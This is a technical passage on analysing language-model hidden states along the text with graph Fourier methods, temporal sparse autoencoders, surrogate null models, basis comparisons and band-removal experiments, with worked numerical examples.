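Wavelets divide every text on the same grid, regardless of where its sentences or quotations begin. Two other methods adapt their components to the data. Graph Fourier analysis uses a model's attention weights to derive a new set of waves for each text. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features from a large collection of hidden states, and some recent versions also use the order of the tokens.

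### Waves on an attention graph

A graph consists of points, here the tokens, and links between them. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of the link between tokens $i$ and $j$, based on the attention between them, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each token's total weight. The matrix $L = D - W$ is the graph's Laplacian. For one coordinate $x$ of the hidden states,

$$x^T L x = \frac12\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

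This sum is small, meaning the signal is smooth, if tokens strongly linked by attention have similar values, even when they are far apart in the text. The eigenvectors of $L$ replace the sines and cosines, and their eigenvalues serve as frequencies. If each token is linked only to its immediate neighbours and all links are equally strong, the eigenvectors are exactly the DCT's waves.

Take the four tokens of "350,500," (two numbers and two commas), and suppose that a left-to-right model has the attention weights

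$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0&0\\0.5&0.2&0.3&0\\0.2&0.5&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To get links without a direction, we average $A$ with its transpose. The link between the two numbers then has a weight of 0.25, as does the link between the two commas. Every link between a number and a comma has a weight of 0.1. Each token's attention to itself cancels out of $L$. The graph has these waves:

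| Values at the four tokens | Frequency on the graph | Sign changes along the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0.7 | 2 |

A signal that alternates between numbers and commas has the highest possible frequency along the text, but on this graph it has the lowest frequency of any wave except the constant one.

A graph can also describe an event compactly. In the earlier eight-token text, which ends with a three-token quotation, suppose all links within the quotation and within the rest of the text have the same weight, and links between the two parts have a lower one. The slowest wave after the constant then has one value outside the quotation and another inside it. The signal 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 needs only this wave and the constant, compared with four Haar coefficients and eight DFT coefficients. The energies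 of the wave and the constant, 1.875 and 1.125, stay the same if the quotation moves, but they don't show where it is, because that information is now in the shape of the wave. The example also works only if attention is weaker between the quotation and the rest of the text than within each part.

### Simple and chaotic number sequences

Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied this analysis to Llama 3.2 3B in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*. They gave the model lists of three-digit numbers separated by commas, with one token per number. Of their ten kinds of sequence, one repeats a single number and six repeat a cycle of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The other three are chaotic, which means that they follow a fixed rule but never settle into a cycle. The periodic sequences and two of the chaotic ones come from the logistic map,

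$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t(1-x_t),$$

which produces longer cycles and then chaos as $r$ grows. The last kind comes from the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos in continuous time. There were 20 sequences of each kind, which the team examined at lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens.

At each layer, they averaged the links over all heads and computed three measures. The normalized Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a rescaled Laplacian, is low when the graph is nearly split into separate groups. The other two, the high-frequency share and the effective number of waves, are graph versions of the DCT measures described earlier. The high-frequency share here covers the faster half of the graph's waves.

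With enough context, all three measures separate simple sequences from chaotic ones. The graphs of chaotic sequences are less connected, and their hidden states have more high-frequency energy and spread it over more waves. For cycles of 32 and 64 numbers, connectivity first falls, as it does for chaotic sequences, then starts to rise at 300 and 400 tokens respectively. A cycle of 64 numbers takes 128 tokens including commas, so the rise starts after about three cycles. In a plot of one such sequence, the tokens of roughly the first cycle form a tight cluster like those in the chaotic sequences, but the tokens of later cycles do not. This is good evidence that the measures respond to repetition as it becomes visible in the text.

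The high-frequency share falls as the context grows. It falls most for constant sequences and short cycles, progressively less as cycles get longer, and least for chaotic sequences. The broad trends also appear in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and SmolLM3, but the kinds of sequence are less distinct in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Instruction tuning also makes long cycles harder to distinguish from chaos.

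When Bao and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each sequence, most of the separation disappeared, even though each sequence kept the same tokens. The number of distinct tokens therefore can't explain the result. But shuffling also makes a periodic sequence unpredictable, so the measures may partly reflect how well the model can predict the next number.

Natural language and computer code gave less connected graphs than any of the number sequences. They also had a larger high-frequency share and a much larger effective number of waves. This comparison is harder to interpret because ordinary text differs from the number sequences in many ways. For example, half of the tokens in a number sequence are commas.

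The team also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted the next number. Apart from the first two layers, skipping layer 14 or 15 worsened predictions on chaotic sequences the most. The high-frequency share has a local peak at layer 15, but later layers with a high effective number of waves mattered less. Skipping a layer removes everything it does, so this experiment can't show whether the model needs the fast graph waves.

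### The same measures in a fixed basis

Bao and colleagues repeated the two hidden-state measures with a DCT along the position axis, which does not use attention. The DCT reproduced the broad trends, including the separation of simple sequences from complex ones as context grew, so the main finding does not depend on the graph. But the values covered a narrower range, and several kinds of sequence were harder to tell apart.

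The one clear disagreement was over the two-number cycle. At every length, the DCT gave it a larger high-frequency share than it gave any longer cycle, while the graph's ladder starts with the two-number cycle. The DCT counts periods of four tokens or less as high-frequency, and two alternating numbers, each followed by a comma, repeat every four tokens. This signal does change quickly, but speed of change doesn't measure complexity.

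The commas may also explain part of the narrower range. Numbers and commas generally had distinct hidden states, so every sequence contains a wave with a period of two tokens. This wave adds high-frequency energy to all ten kinds of sequence in the DCT, but it can be low-frequency on a graph, as in the four-token example. A DCT of the number tokens alone would remove this disadvantage. When the team removed the commas from the graph analysis, the separation there weakened.

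The comparison also relies partly on plots with matching axes, which don't show whether a narrower range is a disadvantage. It is one only if the differences between kinds shrink more than the variation within each kind. Graph measures also use more information, since they combine hidden states with attention. A measure of how concentrated attention is, which ignores the hidden states, also reproduced the broad trends. The graph's advantage over a global basis is therefore real but modest, and limited to finer distinctions. Bao and colleagues did not test wavelets.

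### Do sparse autoencoders ignore the order of tokens?

Write $D$ for the dictionary of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), with one feature per column, and $z_t$ for its code at token $t$, which records how active each feature is. Training minimizes

$$\sum_t\big(\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert^2+\lambda R(z_t)\big),$$

where $R$ penalizes codes with many active features. Lubana and colleagues point out that this is the loss one would choose after assuming

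$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)=\prod_t P(z_t),$$

with the same distribution at every token. In other words, the features active at one token say nothing about those active at the next, and the typical number of active features stays constant through the text. Shuffling the tokens would leave the loss unchanged.

Hidden states don't fit these assumptions, because their correlations and estimated dimension change with position in the text. For this result, Lubana and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and estimated the dimension from $M$ different texts at the same position, using

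$$U=\frac{M^2-M}{\sum_{i\ne j}\cos^2(x_i,x_j)}.$$

This is one divided by the average squared cosine similarity. If the states were spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, it would be about $k$. The artificial comparison signals came from shuffling tokens within each text or averaging the correlations over positions. They are constant by construction, so they show what a stationary signal looks like but do not provide a separate test.

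The estimate is also sensitive to any component that all hidden states share. If one common direction contains 10% of each state's squared length, typical cosines are at least 0.1 and $U$ cannot be much above 100. Reducing that share to 7% would double the limit. Some of the apparent growth in dimension could therefore come from a shrinking common component. Subtracting the average state at each position would show whether it does.

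The assumption of independence still allows an SAE to produce related codes for neighbouring tokens. Similar hidden states usually have similar codes, and the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku stay active over long stretches of a line. However, the loss doesn't reward this continuity.

The limit on active features may be a more serious problem. In a preprint, Lubana and colleagues prove that if hidden states lie on a smooth surface with at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some states that are arbitrarily close together. A smooth path through the text could then look like a series of switches. This becomes more likely if the surface's dimension grows with context. However, some SAEs fix only the average number of active features and can use more when necessary.

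### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose a Temporal SAE, which their preprint calls Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each hidden state into two parts:

$$x_t \approx Dz_{p,t}+Dz_{n,t}.$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ by mixing information from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes the novel code $z_{n,t}$ from what is left over. Only the novel code has to be sparse. The method still assumes that novel codes are independent from token to token, which the team acknowledges may be wrong.

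Suppose a coordinate is 0 before a quotation and 1 inside it. At the first quoted token, every earlier value is 0, so the predictable part is 0 and the novel part is 1. At the next token, attention can pick out the first quoted token, and the predictable part becomes 1. The novel code marks the start of the quotation without using a grid or any later tokens. The predictable part also depends on the current hidden state, which supplies the query that determines which earlier tokens to use, so it is not strictly a prediction from earlier tokens.

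The Temporal SAE reconstructs Gemma's hidden states about as well as ordinary SAEs do. On web text, it explains 79% of the variance, the same as the best of three ordinary types. To find out what each code captures, Lubana and colleagues split the hidden states of short stories with a Fourier transform. They put the boundary at a period of 20 tokens, which left about half the energy on each side. The scores below, from a measure called CKA, show how closely the similarities between tokens in each code match those in the slow or fast part, with 1 as a perfect match:

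| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, ReLU | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary SAE, TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary SAE, BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal SAE, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal SAE, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Ordinary SAEs capture fast changes more than slow ones. The Temporal SAE separates the two much better, partly because it uses an average over earlier tokens, which tends to change slowly. An untrained trailing average would be a useful baseline, and the Fourier filter itself would match the slow part perfectly. The results don't show that the Temporal SAE separates slow from fast changes better than a fixed filter would.

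The team also tested whether the predictable code follows events, using 50 short stories that GPT-5 wrote and divided into events. Tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. But tokens in the same event are also closer together, and any slowly changing signal is more similar at short distances. Comparing pairs at equal distances, with and without an event boundary between them, would show whether events have an effect beyond distance.

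Another test used garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable code recovers the correct reading and ordinary SAEs recover the misleading one. This conclusion is too strong, because Gemma processes text from left to right and its hidden state at "man" cannot depend on "the boat", the words that resolve the ambiguity. A slow code also makes neighbouring words in such a short sentence look related whatever their grammar.

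The separation leaves the slow context hard to interpret. The predictable code that carries it is a dense mixture of about 2,000 dictionary features, which together span only some 20 to 30 effective directions. The novel code's features are sparse, so a researcher can inspect them one by one.

### Training some features to be slow

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use nearly the same name for a different method, the T-SAE. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level information and train these to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can alone. The other 80% fill in the rest. A further loss encourages the high-level codes $z$ of adjacent tokens to resemble each other more than codes from other texts:

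$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}.$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and $i$ and $j$ index the samples in a training batch. The comparison with other texts keeps the features from becoming constant everywhere.

After training, a T-SAE encodes each token separately, whereas a low-pass filter's output changes slowly partly because it averages over tokens. If a T-SAE feature stays active through a paragraph, each token's own hidden state must contain the information. Training a T-SAE is therefore a way to look for directions along which the hidden states change slowly, which the band-by-band probes of Tamkin and colleagues could not identify.

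The extra loss mostly sorts features into slow and fast ones instead of making them smoother overall. Bhalla and colleagues measured each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE with the extra loss averaged 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the rest. A similar SAE without it averaged 0.15 and 0.12. Across all features, the average was 0.13 with the extra loss and 0.14 without it.

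Probes on T-SAE codes did better than probes on other SAEs at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss on part of speech. How well the codes capture the question relative to part of speech depends on which tokens are paired in training. In the small model Pythia 160M, pairing each token with a random one from the preceding stretch of text, instead of with its immediate neighbour, improved recognition of the question by 11 points and worsened part of speech by 10. A T-SAE is therefore also tuned to a particular timescale, which the researcher sets through the loss. It has only two groups of features, whereas a wavelet transform has a separate set of coefficients for each scale.

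Bhalla and colleagues also changed the model's output by strengthening individual features. Another language model judged that, averaged over 30 features, the high-level ones changed the meaning of the text while keeping it more coherent than features from other SAEs did. This is evidence that the slow directions affect what the model writes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since applied T-SAEs to models' written reasoning, which develops over many tokens.

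### What each method gives up

A fixed basis needs no training and uses the same waves for every text and model. A researcher can therefore compare the share of energy at periods above 100 tokens in GPT-2 and Llama without checking whether the two analyses learned different features, though a token may cover a different amount of text in each model. But a fixed basis doesn't account for which tokens belong together, and it treats every coordinate alike.

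A graph supplies that information, but its results are harder to compare. Its waves change with the text, the layer and the model, so a larger high-frequency share can come from different hidden states or from different attention. The choice of individual waves can also be arbitrary. In the four-token example, two waves have the same frequency, and mixtures of them would work equally well. Depending on the mixture, it takes one wave or two to represent the signal 1, 1, −1, −1, so the effective number of waves changes. Exact ties are unlikely in real attention, but with 2,000 waves many frequencies lie close together, and small changes in attention can mix their waves.

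The graph is also only as meaningful as the attention weights. Bao and colleagues removed the start marker and rescaled the remaining weights in each row to sum to one. If a head gives 95% of its attention to the marker, this multiplies its other weights by 20, so a head that gives little attention to the rest of the text can shape the graph as much as one that gives it a lot. Averaging over heads may then blend patterns that serve different purposes. Another problem is that filtering over undirected links lets later tokens affect earlier ones, as a whole-text DCT does. The graph can also be very large, since a text of 128,000 tokens has more than 16 billion attention weights per head before masking.

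Learned features can capture directions that no fixed transform along the tokens would single out, but they depend on their training. Lubana and colleagues trained every SAE themselves, on a billion tokens, because results from published SAEs were "wildly inconsistent" across sources. A dictionary trained on Gemma's hidden states also can't describe Llama's. Some evidence suggests that features generalize beyond their training data. The Temporal SAE trained on the base version of Gemma still separated the user's words from the assistant's in chats with the instruction-tuned version.

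Researchers can combine these methods. A learned feature's activity is a signal along the text, so a wavelet transform can show where it changes and over what span. For one biology question, Bhalla and colleagues saw in a plot that some T-SAE features rose and fell with each multiple-choice option, a pattern that a transform could measure. Hammond, Vandergheynst and Gribonval defined wavelets on graphs in 2011. Researchers could use these on an attention graph, where the links depend on the text and each wavelet would cover only part of it.

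## How can a spectral claim about hidden states be tested?

Many of the findings so far lack a comparison that could have proved them wrong. Bright bands in a scalogram mean little until we know whether an untrained model or a random signal would produce them too. The procedure below makes such comparisons for one layer of an open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, using stretches of 512 tokens. It tests whether the hidden states contain a pattern, which basis describes the pattern best, and whether the model uses the pattern.

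### Preparing the signals

The researcher gives the model several thousand passages of 640 tokens and keeps a window of 512 hidden states from each. Because the windows are the same length, each DCT index corresponds to the same period in every passage. The extra tokens let the window start after the first token, whose very large hidden state would otherwise dominate the spectrum. The researcher uses half of the passages to choose methods and settings, and the other half for the tests.

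The next step is to subtract the positional means, estimated from the first half of the passages. This removes waves that are the same in every text, such as those from GPT-2's position table. Subtracting each coordinate's average over the window then removes the constant term. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) also subtracts this average before measuring how the tokens of a prompt covary. A study of topic should analyze the constant term separately, because it contains much of the information about topic.

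The ends of the window also need attention, because a DFT treats the last token as a neighbour of the first. Schreiber and Schmitz (2008), in *Surrogate time series*, measure the mismatch by its share of the signal's total variation:

$$\gamma = \frac{(x_0-x_{N-1})^2}{\sum_n (x_n-\bar x)^2}.$$

In a smooth signal of 1,500 samples, a mismatch of only 0.45% between the two ends dominated the high frequencies of the spectrum. Cutting the signal to 1,350 samples with nearly equal ends fixed the problem. A researcher can likewise choose a stretch of hidden states whose ends nearly match, since a passage of 640 tokens offers 128 possible windows. No window will match the ends of all the thousands of coordinates, so the best choice is one that suits the coordinates or directions under test. The mismatch matters most for coordinates or directions that change slowly. In a coordinate that jumps at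 every token, a $\gamma$ of about 0.4% is normal, because two unrelated end tokens out of 512 already produce it.

### Null models

A null model preserves some properties of the data and randomizes the rest. If a finding also appears in the null model, the preserved properties are enough to explain it.

| Null model | What it preserves | What the finding doesn't depend on if it persists |
|---|---|---|
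| Untrained network, same texts | the text and the model's design | training |
| Trained network, shuffled text | word frequencies and the model's position code | grammar and the course of the text |
| Hidden states shuffled after the run | the set of vectors | any order along the text |
| Random phases | the power spectrum | where in the text anything happens |

The comparison with an untrained network should use several random initializations. Even without training, hidden states depend on the tokens in the text, so repeated words and punctuation can produce patterns in them.

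Shuffling the text before running the model tests what the model does with words in a meaningless order, whereas shuffling the hidden states afterwards tests whether their order matters at all. Schreiber and Schmitz consider the null hypothesis that order doesn't matter uninteresting for most time series. It is also uninteresting for hidden states, since almost any dependence between neighbouring tokens is enough to reject it.

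Random phases provide the most important null model for a claim about wavelets. Researchers call the resulting signals surrogates. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) lists the steps for a single signal, and Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, extend them to many. For a matrix $H$ of hidden states with 512 rows:

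1. Take the DFT of every column, which gives coefficients $X_{k,j}$ for frequency $k$ and coordinate $j$.
2. Draw a random angle $\varphi_k$ between 0 and $2\pi$ for each $k$ from 1 to 255. Set $\varphi_{512-k}=-\varphi_k$, so that the result is real, and leave $k=0$ and $k=256$ alone.
3. Multiply each $X_{k,j}$ by $e^{i\varphi_k}$, using the same angles for all coordinates.
4. Transform back.

Using the same angles for every coordinate preserves the correlations between coordinates and the power spectrum along every direction in hidden-state space. Using separate angles for each coordinate would preserve only the power spectra of the individual coordinates.

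The eight-token signal 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, in which a quotation fills the last three places, shows the effect. Giving its three adjustable waves the phases 0°, 90° and 180° turns it into

$$0.75,\; 0.75,\; 0.25,\; 0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; 0.25,\; 1.25.$$

The average, the total energy and the whole power spectrum are unchanged, but the quotation has disappeared.

### Why some wavelet findings are not about location

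Suppose a researcher reports that a coordinate has most of its energy in wavelets of 16 tokens. Let $w_s(u)$ be the undecimated wavelet coefficient at scale $s$ and token $u$, with the text wrapped around at its ends, and let $\Psi_s(k)$ be the wavelet's own Fourier transform. Then

$$\sum_u |w_s(u)|^2 = \sum_k |\Psi_s(k)|^2\,|X_k|^2.$$

The right-hand side contains only the power spectrum, so every surrogate has exactly the same energy at every scale. Reporting the energy at each scale therefore only restates information about frequencies.

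A claim about location has to concern how the energy at one scale is spread over the text. In the eight-token example, with the last token joined to the first, the squared differences between neighbouring tokens add up to 2 in both the original and the surrogate. This total comes from two places in the original, the start of the quotation and the join, but from five in the surrogate. For real hidden states, a suitable statistic is the share of a scale's energy in the 5% of positions where it is highest. Even without any events, this share is well above 5% (about 28% for a single coordinate with normally distributed random values), so it has to be compared with the share in surrogates.

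Schreiber and Schmitz recommend a simple rank test. If the null hypothesis is true, the real data have a 1 in 20 chance of having a higher test statistic than all 19 surrogates, so a result that high is significant at the 5% level. Testing for both unusually high and unusually low values requires 39 surrogates. When many texts are tested together, each of the 19 comparisons can use a complete set of surrogates, one per text.

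The statistic should be chosen without looking at the test data. Testing each combination of 32 layers and eight scales separately would give about 13 false positives at the 5% level. Dividing the threshold by 256 would correct for this but require 5,119 surrogates. It takes less computation to standardize the 256 values, use the largest as a single statistic, and do the same for each surrogate.

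#### What a rejection means

Random phases also change the distribution of values, usually toward a bell curve. This matters in an example from Schreiber and Schmitz, who generate a random signal in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, then cube each value. The result has dramatic bursts that would appear as bright bands in a scalogram, but the power spectrum and the distribution of values explain them completely.

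A surrogate can preserve both the DFT magnitudes and the values of the original signal. The procedure starts from a shuffled copy and alternates between two corrections. One restores the original DFT magnitudes, and the other puts the original values back in rank order, so that the smallest value goes where the current signal is lowest. According to *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), the basic version without iteration tests whether the data could be filtered noise transformed by a monotonic function, such as cubing. *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* (2008) warns that the corrections can themselves introduce relations between the phases, so it is worth reporting results for both kinds of surrogate.

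Drift along the text can also cause a test to reject these null hypotheses. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) points out that rejection is trivial when a signal's statistics change. Lubana and colleagues found that hidden states change with position. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation at each position removes the part of this drift that all texts share.

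Rejecting the null hypothesis in a surrogate test shows only that the properties preserved in the surrogates are not enough to explain the data. Failing to reject it shows even less, because the statistic may be insensitive to the pattern. To claim that a coordinate follows quotations, a researcher needs to compare its wavelet energy near quotation marks with its energy near the positions reached by shifting all the marks by the same random number of tokens.

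### Comparing bases fairly

A reconstruction from all the coefficients is perfect in any basis, so a fair comparison has to limit their number. Let $c_i$ be the coefficients in an orthonormal basis and $S_n$ the set of the $n$ largest in magnitude. The error after keeping only these is

$$E_n = 1-\frac{\sum_{i\in S_n}c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

Plotting $E_n$ against $n$ gives one curve per basis. The table shows these errors for two eight-token signals with their averages subtracted. It is only an illustration and is not evidence about real hidden states. The slow wave is the DCT basis wave at index 1.

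| Signal | Basis | Largest 1 (%) | Largest 2 (%) | Largest 3 (%) | Slowest 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation at the end | DCT | 25.2 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Quotation at the end | Haar | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Slow wave | DCT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow wave | Haar | 17.9 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

For the quotation, Haar leaves a smaller error than the DCT when each keeps its three largest coefficients, but the DCT leaves a smaller error when each keeps one coefficient, or three chosen in advance. In the surrogate above, the three largest Haar coefficients leave an error of 6.7%, compared with 0 for the quotation, so some of Haar's advantage comes from the location of the jump. For real texts, the researcher should repeat the whole comparison on surrogates.

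The effect of the selection rule also appears in real data. In *Beyond Selection*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bases for the vectors that represent an image in a vision-language model. With a fixed block of 32 coefficients, the DCT and Haar bases each kept about 51% of the energy, while a random basis and the untransformed vectors kept about 4%. The gap largely disappeared when they instead chose the largest coefficients for each image. In their finished compression system, which reduces an image to 16 vectors, replacing the DCT with Haar or untransformed vectors lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points. Images may differ from text in this respect, but the result is a reason not to assume that wavelets will do better.

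Keeping only the largest coefficients makes any signal look compressible. In Gaussian noise, the largest tenth of the coefficients contain about 44% of the energy, whatever the basis. The plot should therefore include a random basis to show how much of the apparent compression comes from selection alone.

The choice also has a cost, because a reader of the compressed signal must know which coefficients it contains. Recording a choice of 50 out of 512 takes

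$$\log_2\binom{512}{50}\approx 232\text{ bits}.$$

At 8 bits per coefficient, the total of 632 bits could store 79 coefficients from a fixed list. A fair test therefore compares 50 freely chosen wavelets with both the 79 slowest DCT waves and 50 freely chosen DCT waves. If all 4,096 coordinates share one choice of wavelets, recording that choice takes a negligible number of bits per coordinate, but the choice can't be adapted to events in individual coordinates.

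The principal components here are 512 waves along the text that the researcher learns from other passages. For any fixed number of components, they give the lowest possible average error on the passages they were learned from. But learning them sets 130,816 free angles, so they can fit chance patterns in a small sample, and their curve must be computed on held-out texts. The researcher should also choose the wavelet using the first half of the passages. Averaging over shifts helps too, because a jump's position relative to the Haar grid changes the result.

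Zhong and colleagues give a bound that shows when a global basis must do badly. If a signal of $N$ values has at most $s$ that are nonzero, and no entry of the basis exceeds $\mu/\sqrt N$ in magnitude, then $m$ coefficients can contain at most a share of

$$\frac{m\mu^2 s}{N}$$

of its energy. For the DCT, $\mu^2$ is at most 2. A single spike in 512 tokens therefore needs at least 128 DCT coefficients to capture half of its energy, whereas one Haar coefficient is enough.

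#### The closest published comparison

No published study seems to have made this comparison in order to interpret a language model. The closest is *STaMP* (Federici, Del Chiaro and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for storing a model's activations, the vectors that enter its matrix multiplications, with fewer bits. The method transforms the activations along the text so that a few vectors contain most of the energy, then stores those vectors more precisely than the rest.

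In layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, the DCT concentrated the energy nearly as well as principal components. The Haar transform came close, though its energies fell in a few distinct steps. The team attributes the DCT's success to the fact that correlations between tokens depend mainly on how far apart the tokens are. Perplexity was similar with the DCT, the Haar transform and a basis of square waves spanning the whole text. Adding the Haar transform to one existing method lowered perplexity from 9.05 to 8.66, compared with 6.14 for the uncompressed model.

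This is good evidence that the DCT suits the average correlations in hidden states, but much weaker evidence against using wavelets to describe single texts. Federici and colleagues averaged the energy of each component over texts. An event that occurs at a different token each time leaves only a smooth correlation in the average. Surrogates with random phases would give nearly the same energies, so this measure could not have detected the advantage wavelets are supposed to have.

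*WNet* (2026) compares wavelet and Fourier bases in new models, so its results are only indirect evidence about ordinary ones. Its model replaces attention with a wavelet transform, and the comparison models include FNet, which uses a Fourier transform. All the models have the same data, depth, width and training budget. One of them cannot mix tokens at all, which makes it a good control because it shows which scores need no context.

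### Why a successful probe is not enough

A real pattern may play no part in the model's predictions. Suppose one layer writes the topic of a text along a direction $v$, and none of the later weights respond to $v$. A probe could then read the topic perfectly, but deleting $v$ would not change the predictions. Barez and colleagues describe such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. They add that a probe may succeed by using a related property. For example, a probe for a word's part of speech may rely on the word's frequency.

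Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained a filter that raised a probe's accuracy at classifying topics without changing BERT. Probe accuracy depends on how easily a particular classifier can extract a property. Filtering can make that easier, so a gain in accuracy may not be evidence about what BERT does.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on a control task, where the labels are random. When the property changes slowly through a text, as topic does, the random labels should too. A researcher could give each document its own random label, run its two halves through the model separately, train the probe on the first halves and test it on the second. If a probe on the slow waves predicts these labels well, the waves help to recognize any document, and their success with topic is less specific than it seems. A probe on an untrained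 network is another useful baseline, but neither control shows whether the model uses the information.

### Removing a band or a block

Testing use requires changing the hidden states and letting the model continue. Let the columns of $B$ be the waves to remove, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and let $M$ contain the positional means. At one layer, the researcher replaces the hidden states by

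$$H' = H - BB^T(H-M)$$

and measures how much the loss on later tokens rises. $B$ can contain a band of DCT waves or a single wavelet. Subtracting $M$ first leaves the model's ordinary position code in place.

Filtering the whole text would spoil this experiment by mixing the hidden states of later tokens into those of earlier ones. Suppose we remove the "word" band and keep the slowest 130 of 512 DCT waves. In the middle of the text, each new hidden state contains about 0.25 times the old one and 0.23 times that of the next token, which the model has to predict. To avoid this, we can filter only the first 384 tokens and measure the loss on predictions from the remaining 128. This tests whether predictions at later tokens depend on the band through attention. It doesn't detect any use of the band at the filtered tokens, or any information already copied to later tokens in lower layers.

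Any large change to the hidden states will probably raise the loss, so the rise from removing a band needs a comparison. One option is to remove random waves with the same total energy. If two slow waves have 10% of the energy, matching them takes about 51 random waves out of 512, which cover many more frequencies. A second comparison keeps the frequencies the same by taking that band from a different text, scaling it to equal energy, and subtracting it from the original hidden states. This change is as large and as slow as removing the text's own band but has the wrong content. If removing the text's own band raises the loss more than both comparisons do, the model probably relies on what the band contains.

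Wavelets allow a more specific prediction. When a quotation starts in the middle of a 32-token Haar block, removing the block's difference component makes the average hidden states of its two halves equal, apart from the positional means. If the model uses this component to track that a quotation is open, the loss should rise most at the closing quotation mark. Removing components of the same width and energy elsewhere in the text should have less effect there. A band of DCT waves cannot provide this test because removing it changes the hidden states throughout the text.

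The experiment can also be limited to one direction. Barez and colleagues describe amnesic probing, which finds a probe's direction, deletes it from the hidden states and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. With $v$ scaled to length one,

$$H' = H - BB^T(H-M)\,vv^T$$

deletes only the chosen waves along that direction. If removing the slow part of a topic direction does as much damage as removing the whole direction, the model relies mainly on the slow part.

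A rise in loss is still imperfect evidence, because the altered hidden states may be unlike any the model normally produces. Removing a quarter, half and then all of the band helps, since the smaller changes keep the hidden states closer to normal. If the loss hardly rises, the model may have the same information elsewhere, as in the addition experiments by Zhou and colleagues. A researcher who finds no effect at one layer should therefore remove the band at several layers at once before concluding that the model does not use it.
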